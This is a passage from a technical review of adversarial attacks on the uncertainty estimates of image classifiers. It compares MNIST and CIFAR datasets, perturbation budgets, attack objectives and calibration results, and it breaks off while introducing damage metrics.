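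MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of single digits. Census Bureau employees and high school students copied the digits onto forms, and each label is the digit they were asked to copy. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle as the classes of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, such as trees and large carnivores. The creators of both CIFAR sets searched the internet for each class name, and human labellers removed the images that did not match.

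Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in all three test sets. They used a network's predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers and counted the label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. They found 15 errors in MNIST, 54 in CIFAR-10 and 585 in CIFAR-100. The true numbers are probably higher, since the workers saw only the flagged images. Some of the counted errors are really ambiguous images. For 32 of the 54 in CIFAR-10, no answer won a majority.

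Label errors matter more for uncertainty than for accuracy, because they are concentrated among a classifier's apparent mistakes. If a classifier agrees with 80% of CIFAR-100's test labels, up to 585 of its 2,000 apparent mistakes could be images with faulty labels. When the classifier is right about such an image and justifiably confident, the test counts its answer as a confident mistake.

### Comparing perturbation budgets

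The usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets come from Mądry and colleagues, who used 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. On the 0 to 1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for both CIFAR sets. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses 128/255 in $\ell_2$, which is almost the same as 0.5.

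An attacker who changes all $n$ values of an image by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ makes an $\ell_2$ change of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For MNIST this is $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, and for CIFAR it is $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} = 1.74$.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 28 × 28, greyscale | 32 × 32, colour | 32 × 32, colour |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
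| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Training images per class | About 6,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Label errors found in the test set | 0.15% | 0.54% | 5.85% |
| Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Largest $\ell_2$ change within that budget | 8.4 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Usual $\ell_2$ budget | No single standard | 128/255 | 128/255 |

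The two CIFAR budgets also allow different changes. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over a whole image alters each value by only 2.3/255. The same budget also allows a single value to change by half its range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Some tests far exceed both budgets. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ radii of up to 4.0, eight times the usual budget if pixels run from 0 to 1.

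The usual perturbation budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are more alike when compared with the size of perturbation that changes a network's prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that the smallest label-changing $\ell_\infty$ perturbations it found for ordinarily trained networks averaged 0.066 on MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10. The usual budgets are about 4.5 and 5 times these averages. At such budgets most undefended classifiers will probably fail badly, however they estimate uncertainty, so a test also needs smaller budgets to show differences between classifiers.

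A budget can also be too large for a meaningful test. Croce and colleagues follow budgets from the literature that should leave the true label unchanged, but a person could become less sure of the label well before it changes. Mądry and colleagues remark that $\ell_2$ perturbations of 4.5 on MNIST could confuse even a human. A perturbation of that size can turn 20 pixels from black to white. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows a larger $\ell_2$ change but cannot fully switch any pixel.

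*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation size of 8/255 is already unrealistically large on CIFAR-10. Its evidence is that simple detectors catch nearly all images perturbed by AutoAttack, the set of four attacks RobustBench uses, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so its detectability may reflect a weakness of the attack rather than an unrealistic perturbation size. The paper also found that gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution increases, and doubts that results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger images.

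### Normalised pixels

Many programs normalise images before classifying them, by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. If an attack applies its budget to the normalised values, the budget is smaller than stated on the original pixel scale. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a budget of 0.3 after normalisation is only 0.09 on the original scale. For CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.25, so 8/255 becomes about 2/255. An $\ell_2$ radius shrinks by the same factor.

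Normalisation also changes the limits on pixel values, so that black in MNIST becomes about −0.42 and white about 2.82. An attack that still clips values to between 0 and 1 would turn the black background dark grey and the white strokes mid-grey, a far larger change than the budget allows. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the classifier, so the attack works on the original pixels.

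### MNIST's black-and-white pixels

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A very simple defence is therefore to round every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.1 can rise to 0.4 within a budget of 0.3, but it still rounds to 0, so the attacker can affect at most about 6% of the pixels. With rounding, an ordinary network had an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box attack that repeats FGSM in small steps, which is similar to the error rate of a network with adversarial training.

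Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used a wider range of attacks in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* and found rounding less effective. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 64% for their network with rounding, 88% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and 0% for an ordinary network. Rounding still accounts for a large part of the gap between no defence and the best-known defence.

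The same rounding would protect any uncertainty estimate. If two images are identical after rounding, the network gives them the same AU and the same EU, however poor those estimates are. A method's uncertainty could therefore appear robust on MNIST only because the network's first layer removes small changes in brightness.

Both defences, rounding and adversarial training, fail when the attacker is allowed slightly different changes to the image. When *Ensemble Adversarial Training* rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, although both misclassified fewer than 5% of digits that were only rotated. Flipping five random pixels as well brought both below 50%. In $\ell_2$ distance, Schott and colleagues needed a median change of only 1.4 to fool the adversarially trained network,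 compared with 1.1 for an ordinary one, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy even at 4.5. The two results differ mostly because Schott and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted labels and no gradients.

One suspected reason is that the adversarially trained network learns filters that output zero below a threshold, which hides the gradient from an attacker. However, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and hidden gradients.

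Even the choice of 0.3 as the perturbation budget affects which classifier is more accurate. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that rounds the pixels and then checks how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce the image. At 0.3 it was 77% accurate, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network, but at 0.35 it would have been well ahead. Plotting accuracy over several budgets would show this reversal, which a result at one budget can't.

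Photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, so rounding each pixel to black or white would destroy much of the image. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that robustness depends heavily on such properties of the data. A good result on MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence for a method. In a preliminary experiment, Schott and colleagues' approach was only 54% accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

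### One label per image

All three datasets give each image a single label. In MNIST, a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is labelled 4 if the writer was asked for a 4. The labels therefore don't reveal an image's true aleatoric uncertainty (AU), so a test can show that an attack changed a classifier's AU estimate but not whether the original estimate was accurate.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues partly filled this gap with CIFAR-10H, introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They asked 2,571 people to sort CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes and collected 511,400 answers, between 47 and 63 for each image. The distribution of answers for an image estimates its true class probabilities. For example, if 40 of 51 people see a cat and 11 see a dog, the entropy is 0.52 nats, and a classifier's AU should be close to that.

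The estimate is rough because, with 51 answers, the share of people who see a cat has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If one person in a hundred would see something else in an image, all 51 still have a 60% chance of agreeing, and the image's AU would then look like zero. Some disagreement also comes from careless clicking, although Peterson and colleagues excluded 14 participants who failed checks with obvious images. CIFAR-10H covers only the test set, so anyone who trains on it needs to hold some of those images back for testing.

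Few CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) scored each test image as one minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, and only about 2% scored above 0.7. An average over the whole test set is therefore a very poor measure of how a classifier handles real ambiguity.

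The ambiguous images are also the hardest to classify under attack. Zhang and Evans took a robust network that was 59.5% accurate under attack and let it skip the most ambiguous 2% of images, roughly 200. Its accuracy rose to 60.4%, which implies that it had labelled only about 30 of those 200 correctly. Some tests of uncertainty keep only the images that the network still labels correctly under attack, which would discard most of the images with high AU.

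Ambiguous versions of MNIST, such as the one that Mukhoti and colleagues used, add digits designed to fit more than one class. If half of a digit's labels are 4 and half are 9, its AU is 0.693 nats by construction. Researchers can generate as many of these images as a test needs, but the label proportions depend on the generation method and might not match people's judgments. Ambiguity also depends on the list of classes. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* gives the example of a handwritten 5 that could be the letter S. That image isn't ambiguous in MNIST, where every class is a digit.

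### The number of classes

The maximum possible entropy is twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and dividing by it doesn't make results comparable. Suppose a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Its entropy is 0.94 nats with ten classes (41% of the maximum) and 1.42 nats with a hundred (31%). The hundred-class classifier therefore looks less certain by raw entropy but more certain by normalized entropy, although both classifiers give their top class the same probability.

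CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so EU is likely to be higher there before any attack. This leaves more EU for an over-confidence attack to remove. A well-trained ensemble already agrees on nearly all ordinary MNIST digits, so an attacker can hardly lower its EU further. Over-confidence tests on MNIST are therefore more informative with ambiguous or unfamiliar images.

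Comparing results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 does not isolate the effect of scarce data, because CIFAR-100 also has more classes, more label errors and many classes that look alike, including five kinds of tree. A cleaner experiment would compare training on 500 images per class from CIFAR-10 with training on the full set. Results for single classes are also less precise on CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class. A measured per-class accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

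### Unfamiliar images

Tests of epistemic uncertainty often include out-of-distribution images. For MNIST, these usually come from FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, or notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. For example, in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tried to raise the model's predictive entropy on MNIST digits and lower it on notMNIST letters, so that the two would be hard to tell apart by entropy. For CIFAR-10, the usual choices are CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street.

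These pairs vary a lot in difficulty. House numbers look nothing like animals or vehicles, and a classifier might separate clothing from digits just by the amount of grey. Both CIFAR sets, however, are subsets of the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and several of their classes are similar. CIFAR-100 has buses, leopards, wolves and cattle, as well as pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 deliberately leaves out of both "automobile" and "truck". A CIFAR-10 classifier that confidently labels a pickup truck "truck" fails the test, but many people would give the same answer. notMNIST has a milder version of this problem, since an I can look just like a 1 and a B like an 8.

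Using CIFAR-100 as OOD test data is also unfair if one of the classifiers was trained on it. Kopetzki and colleagues compared four kinds of Dirichlet network and trained only the Prior Network on OOD images, using FashionMNIST when the task was MNIST and CIFAR-100 when the task was CIFAR-10. If a test then used the same datasets as OOD data, the Prior Network would have an advantage, because it alone was trained to reject that kind of image. A fairer test would train the Prior Network on CIFAR-100 and compare all four networks on SVHN.

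Extra training data can cause the same problem less visibly. Croce and colleagues note that many robust classifiers train on extra images, often from a set that Carmon and colleagues assembled. That set also comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, so anyone who tests such a classifier on CIFAR-100 should first check for overlap.

Even a fair OOD dataset covers only a few of the ways an image can be unfamiliar. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave some digit a probability of at least 90%. This worked on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, and the resulting images did not look like digits.

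## What an attack on uncertainty optimises

Within the perturbation budget, an over-confidence attack minimises an uncertainty measure $U(x+\delta)$, and an under-confidence attack maximises it. The preprint of *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* swaps the labels on the two attacks' formulas, an error that the journal version corrects.

Attackers seldom optimise $U$ directly. They usually minimise a simpler loss that is lowest at the prediction they want. In the table below, $\bar p$ is the predictive distribution over $K$ classes, $y$ is the true label, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $p^{(m)}$ is the prediction of ensemble member $m$. In addition to the knowledge listed in the table, the attacker needs the model's gradients, a substitute network or many queries.

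| Attack | What the attacker minimises | Knowledge about the image | Effect on AU and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label attack | $\ln \bar p_y$ | True label | Often up near the decision boundary, then down |
| Over-confidence | $-\ln \bar p_{\hat y}$ | None | Both approach zero |
| Under-confidence | $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln \bar p_k$ | None | Their sum rises, through either or both |
| Minimum variance | $\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m\big(p_k^{(m)}\big)$ | None | EU approaches zero, AU can go either way |
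| Label-preserving | $\bar p_{\hat y}$ if the label is right, $-\bar p_{\hat y}$ if it is wrong | True label | Sum usually rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones |
| OOD disguise | $-\ln \bar p_{\hat y}$ | That the image is OOD | Both approach zero |
| Hybrid | $\ln \bar p_y$, with extra steps that raise the variance | True label | EU rises at first |

### Label attacks

A label attack raises the cross-entropy $-\ln \bar p_y$ and has no term for uncertainty. With two classes, total uncertainty rises and then falls as the attack proceeds. A network that gives the true label a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.199 nats. The entropy rises to 0.693 at the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0.056 once the wrong class reaches 0.99. In an ensemble, the members rarely cross the boundary together. If one still predicts (0.9, 0.1) when another has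 reached (0.1, 0.9), EU is 0.368 nats, more than half of the total. EU falls again once both members assign high probability to the second class.

With ten classes, the effect on entropy is less predictable because the label loss depends only on the true label's probability. Once that is close to zero, the remaining probability could all be on one wrong class, giving an entropy of zero, or be spread evenly over all nine, giving 2.197 nats, and the loss would be the same. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* found that CLIP's entropy fell under several different label attacks, so in that model at least, the probability tends to concentrate on one wrong class.

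An attacker can ensure this by choosing a wrong class to target in advance. The adaptive attack that evaded the dropout-variance detector on CIFAR-10 minimised $-\ln \bar p_c$, where $c$ is the most likely wrong class. Ledda and colleagues call this the auto-target attack and describe the same two stages, in which variance grows while the label flips and then shrinks as class $c$ becomes dominant. The CIFAR-10 attack needed such large perturbations partly because it had to get past the peak in variance before it could lower the uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues instead required their attack to give the wrong class a confidence above 95% while keeping uncertainty no higher than on the original image.

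### Over-confidence attacks

An attacker who doesn't care whether the label is right need not move the image across a decision boundary. Any class could serve as the target, but the predicted class is easiest because it already has the highest probability. Ledda and colleagues' stabilising attack therefore minimises $-\ln \bar p_{\hat y}$. It needs no true labels, so an attacker can apply it to any incoming image.

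This loss depends only on the average prediction, but it also makes the members agree. No member can give a class a probability above 1, so if the average is close to 1, no member can be far below it. If five members give a class an average of 0.99, each must give it at least 0.95. Agreement also follows from the entropy decomposition, because neither AU nor EU can exceed total uncertainty, which is at most 0.078 nats with ten classes and an average of 0.99.

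The argument holds only when the attack gets close to its goal. A partly successful attack can lower total uncertainty and still raise EU. Suppose two members both predict (0.7, 0.3), and a perturbation moves one to (0.99, 0.01) and the other to (0.75, 0.25). Both become more confident, and total uncertainty falls from 0.611 to 0.386 nats, but EU rises from zero to 0.077 because one member moved further than the other. At small budgets, a test should therefore measure the two components separately.

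To lower DUQ's uncertainty, the attacker moves the image's feature vector towards the nearest class centroid, since DUQ has no members to bring into agreement. Ledda and colleagues point out that a label attack on DUQ does much the same thing, but towards a different centroid, and needs no additional perturbation to lower the uncertainty.

### Under-confidence attacks

Their 2023 paper described the under-confidence attack only in theory. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* later supplied a loss, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

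$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \bar p_k$$

The loss is lowest when the ensemble's average prediction is uniform, where total uncertainty is $\ln K$. This determines the sum of AU and EU but not how much each contributes. For example, with five members and ten classes, if every member predicts the uniform distribution, AU is 2.303 nats and EU is zero. If each member instead splits its probability evenly between two classes that no other member predicts, the average is still uniform and the loss is the same, but AU is 0.693 nats and EU is 1.609 nats, the highest value five members can reach.

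An attacker can remove this freedom by calculating the loss for each member and averaging the losses. This average reaches its minimum only when every member's prediction is uniform, so a completely successful attack puts all the uncertainty into AU. Two papers could both report an "under-confidence attack with a uniform target" and find opposite effects on EU because one averages the probabilities and the other averages the losses. For a single softmax network, the two versions are the same.

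The uniform-target loss also ranks predictions differently from entropy. Consider a ten-class prediction that gives two classes 0.5 each and the other eight one in a million. Its entropy is 0.69 nats and its loss is 11.2. A prediction with 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a lower entropy, 0.50 nats, but a much better (lower) loss, 4.2, because the smallest probabilities dominate the loss. An attack with a small budget might therefore slightly raise the probabilities of very unlikely classes when it could have made the top two equally likely. However, the loss has a strong gradient on very confident predictions, where the entropy gradient nearly vanishes. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this helps mainly when the entropy gradient is small enough to be lost to rounding.

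### Minimum-variance attacks

The minimum-variance attack of Ledda and colleagues targets disagreement directly. Over $S$ dropout passes or ensemble members, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \sum_k \big(p_k^{(s)}\big)^2 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2,$$

which is the EU term of the Brier decomposition. The attacker needs the individual predictions but no labels. They minimised the logarithm of the variance because it worked better. Taking the logarithm leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged, so the improvement in a sign-based attack like theirs was probably a matter of numerical precision.

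This objective does not stop AU from rising. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), total uncertainty is 0.562 nats, of which 0.063 is EU. Moving both to (0.9, 0.1) or both to (0.5, 0.5) removes the variance, but the first lowers total uncertainty to 0.325 nats and the second raises it to 0.693. An attacker who minimises variance could therefore cause a system that rejects high-entropy images to reject more of them. Ledda and colleagues found that the stabilising attack, which does not have this problem, was more effective overall.

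### Swapping the confidence of right and wrong answers

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the ranking of predictions. A system that accepts only its most confident predictions relies on right answers ranking above wrong ones, so their attack, ACE, lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Writing $\gamma = 1$ for a right answer and $\gamma = -1$ for a wrong one, the attacker solves

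$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \gamma \, \bar p_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \quad \text{while } \hat y \text{ stays the predicted class.}$$

ACE takes one step along the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does. If the step changes the label, ACE shrinks it and tries again, and it leaves the image unchanged if no attempt succeeds. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone won't reveal the attack. ACE can also do damage with a very small perturbation, because a correct prediction only has to fall below an incorrect one in the confidence ranking and doesn't have to reach the decision boundary.

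ACE was tested on ImageNet against softmax confidence, deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output for rejecting images. Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. In one example, the attack left the network more confident when it labelled a pair of binoculars as a tank than when it correctly labelled a real tank.

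In the black-box version, the attacker calculates the gradient on an ensemble of other networks and uses only the target's predicted label. The attacker lowers or raises the ensemble's softmax score, regardless of how the target measures uncertainty. Even with full access to the target, attacking the softmax score sometimes worked better than attacking the target's own uncertainty measure. For example, an attack on SelectiveNet's softmax output did more damage than one on its rejection output.

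The attack's main weakness, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge, is that the attacker must know the true label of every image. This is hard to do in their own motivating example, where an attacker who wants a lender's model to approve people who will default must know who will default, which the lender itself does not know.

Galil and El-Yaniv describe ACE as the first algorithm to attack only the uncertainty of any model with any uncertainty measure. The claim is fair for a method this general, but Kopetzki and colleagues had attacked the uncertainty of Dirichlet networks a year earlier.

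### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also kept the predicted label fixed, but aimed at the match between confidence and accuracy. They defined four attacks:

- The under-confidence attack minimises the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival, $\bar p_{\hat y} - \max_{j \ne \hat y} \bar p_j$.
- The over-confidence attack minimises $1 - \bar p_{\hat y}$.
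- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the first on right answers and the second on wrong ones, as ACE does, and is the only one of the four that needs true labels.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

They measured damage by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For their black-box tests they adapted Square Attack, which proposes random changes to the image and keeps those that improve the objective. On CIFAR-100 they attacked a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 88.1% accuracy, and a Vision Transformer (ViT) with 93.5%:

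| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: average confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | 0.064 | 0.882 |
| Under-confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 0.572 | 0.404 |
| Over-confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 0.043 | 0.974 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 0.616 | 0.431 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.471 |

The over-confidence attack looks weak here because it had almost no room to raise ECE. If every prediction had a confidence of 1, ECE would equal the error rate, which is about 0.12 for the ResNet. The ViT was under-confident before the attack, so raising its confidence improved its calibration. The maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE much further, because it can push the confidence of wrong answers up to 1 and that of right answers down to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With accuracy $q$, the highest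 possible ECE is therefore $(1-q) + q(1 - 1/K) = 1 - q/K$, or 0.99 for the ResNet. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the attack's shortfall from this maximum to their limit on the number of attack steps.

The under-confidence objective may also contribute, because it reaches its minimum as soon as two classes are tied. Each tied class can still have a probability of up to one half, far above the 1/100 of a uniform prediction. The ResNet's average confidence of 0.465 under this attack is about what many such ties would produce. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.605, so an attack with a uniform target could in principle do far more damage.

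Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet predictions that started near 90%, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. For the ViT, it needed 20 and 884. Part of this asymmetry arises because an equal change in percentage points is much harder to achieve near the top of the scale. The ResNet's confidence ended at 77.9% when lowered and 99.0% when raised. These are shifts of 0.9 and 2.4 in log-odds, which track the difference between the scores before the softmax.

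Keeping the label fixed also made the attacks harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on the frequency content of images separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, scoring 100, where chance gives 50. It scored 70.5 against the under-confidence version and 52.3 against the over-confidence version. A detector based on distance in feature space did better, scoring 90.2 and 78.1, down from 99.8 against the ordinary attack. Obadinma and colleagues call the attacks effective even at a noise level of 0.05, but that is larger than the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

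Images crafted on the ViT also harmed the ResNet, though less. A white-box under-confidence attack on the ViT raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.196. When the two networks' predictions were averaged and the ViT was attacked again, the pair's average confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.637, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Since average confidence and accuracy can differ by no more than the ECE, the pair's accuracy must have fallen below 70%. An attack that preserves one network's label doesn't necessarily preserve another's.

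### Disguising unfamiliar images

In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) started from out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which the classifier should reject, and tried to raise its confidence above the acceptance threshold. Since a threshold gives no useful gradient, they minimised $-\ln \bar p_{\hat y}$, the same over-confidence loss as before, and recalculated the predicted class at every step. The attacker only has to know that the image is OOD, which is an easy requirement for someone trying to get such an image accepted.

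They trained on MNIST and tested on notMNIST letters, then trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN house numbers. The classifier rejected every image on which its confidence was 0.9 or lower. Besides deep ensembles and DUQ, they tested DUE and SNGP, two methods that put a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data, on top of a network. The table gives the share of OOD images each method rejected:

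| Method | notMNIST, clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | SVHN, clean | Budget 0.016 | Budget 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% | 26% | 21% | 53% | 39% or 43% | 76% |
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 40% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 11% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

The paper gives two different figures for the ensemble on SVHN at the smallest budget. The ranking of the methods also changes between datasets. DUE accepted nearly every perturbed letter but rejected most of the perturbed house numbers, so a ranking on one pair of datasets is weak evidence for the ranking on another.

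The comparison with the ensemble is unfair because Zeng and colleagues attacked it in a single step, whereas the other methods faced ten steps on SVHN. That probably explains why the ensemble rejected more SVHN images at the largest budget than with no attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a well-executed attack can't get weaker as the budget grows, but a single full-sized step can overshoot. Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that each dataset has its own best budget is true of their one-step attack but not of the ensemble's vulnerability.

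The DUQ figures also need caution, because Zeng and colleagues normalised DUQ's kernel values into probabilities. This keeps the image's relative distances to the centroids but discards its absolute distance from them, which is the sole basis of DUQ's uncertainty.

### Hybrids of loss and uncertainty

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, used uncertainty as a means of changing the label. They ran 50 dropout passes, took the variance of each class's probability and averaged over classes to get a measure $U$ of EU. Raising $U$ moves the image to where the passes disagree, which is often near a decision boundary. The hybrid attack adds a step that raises the label loss $L$, and then clips the image to the budget:

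$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x U(x^t)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

On MNIST with a budget of 0.15, the attack using the label loss alone fooled the network on 82.6% of the images it had classified correctly, the attack using uncertainty alone on 76.1%, and the hybrid on 85.1%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 89.4%, 86.8% and 91.1%. The stated CIFAR-10 budget is only 0.2/255, a fortieth of the usual one, on images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Such high success rates are surprising at that budget, which could be a misprint.

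Tuna and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the uncertainty gradient corrects for flaws in the trained network's loss surface. For one MNIST digit, the highest loss they found was 3.78 along the loss gradient, 3.71 along the uncertainty gradient and 4.17 along both. For another, the corresponding values were 0.29, 0.81 and 0.85. A simpler explanation is that the hybrid attack takes larger steps. On the first digit, the two gradients had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels, and the hybrid moves each of those pixels by $2\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$. Their comparison doesn't include a label attack with a doubled step, so it can't separate the two explanations.

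Another attack raised EU until the label changed and then lowered it, to produce a confident mistake. It succeeded less often, on 65.4% of MNIST digits and 83.0% of CIFAR-10 images. It can fail when EU peaks beyond the decision boundary, because lowering the EU of an image that has just crossed the boundary then moves it back to the original class.

Attacks on EU date back to at least 2021, when the hybrid attack by Tuna and colleagues followed the gradient of dropout variance. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* nevertheless describes the 2023 paper by Ledda and colleagues as the only earlier study of EU in this setting.

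### Choosing the whole distribution

Arce and colleagues later let the attacker choose any target distribution $\pi$ over the classes and minimise its divergence from the prediction, $D(\pi\,\|\,\bar p)$. If $\pi$ puts all its probability on the predicted class, this is the over-confidence loss. If $\pi$ is uniform, it is the under-confidence loss minus a constant. The attacker can also choose a target between these two, such as a believable confidence of 0.7. A second version of their attack moves a single expected quantity towards a chosen value. They also describe PGD+, a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that alternates between steps against the prediction and steps against the uncertainty.

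The method of Arce and colleagues also removes a bias in attacks on sampled models. The attacker wants the gradient of $\ln \bar p_k$, but a few dropout passes give only a rough estimate of $\bar p_k$, and the logarithm of a rough estimate is too low on average. Suppose half the passes give a class 0.1 and half give it 0.9. The logarithm of the true average, 0.5, is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms from single passes is −1.20. An attack with one pass per step therefore optimises the average of the individual losses, which for a uniform target pushes the uncertainty into AU. The method removes the bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen numbers of samples, which takes more computation.

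Even if the attacker chooses $\pi$ freely, it fixes only the average prediction, not the split between AU and EU. To change only one component, the attacker has to include it in the objective, which requires access to each member's predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the split between AU and EU is standard in selective prediction and OOD detection, so an attacker has good reason to target one component.

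## Metrics for the damage done to uncertainty

An attack can raise or lower the reported uncertainty, make errors harder to distinguish from correct predictions, make the predicted probabilities inaccurate, or make unfamiliar images look familiar to the classifier. No single metric measures all four effects, and which of two attacks is worse can depend on the metric.

This invented example shows how the metrics disagree. A classifier labels ten images as 4 or 9, and its confidence is the probability of the class it picks. Two attacks each raise the number of wrong labels from two to four. To keep the arithmetic simple, both attacks keep the same ten confidence values and change only which of them belong to wrong labels. Each row therefore represents a position in the confidence ranking, not a particular image.

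| Rank | Confidence | Before | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | right | right |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | right | right |
| 6 | 0.85 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | 0.75 | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | 0.65 | wrong | right | wrong |
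| 10 | 0.55 | right | wrong | wrong |

### How far the values move

The simplest metric is the mean shift, the average uncertainty after the attack minus the average before. In the example it is zero for both attacks, although each doubled the number of errors. Changes in opposite directions also cancel, so the mean shift poorly measures an attack like ACE, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Averaging the absolute changes prevents this cancellation but still describes only the effect of one attack.

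*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* instead measures how far an attacker could go in both directions. The uncertainty span of an image is the highest entropy reachable within the perturbation budget minus the lowest:

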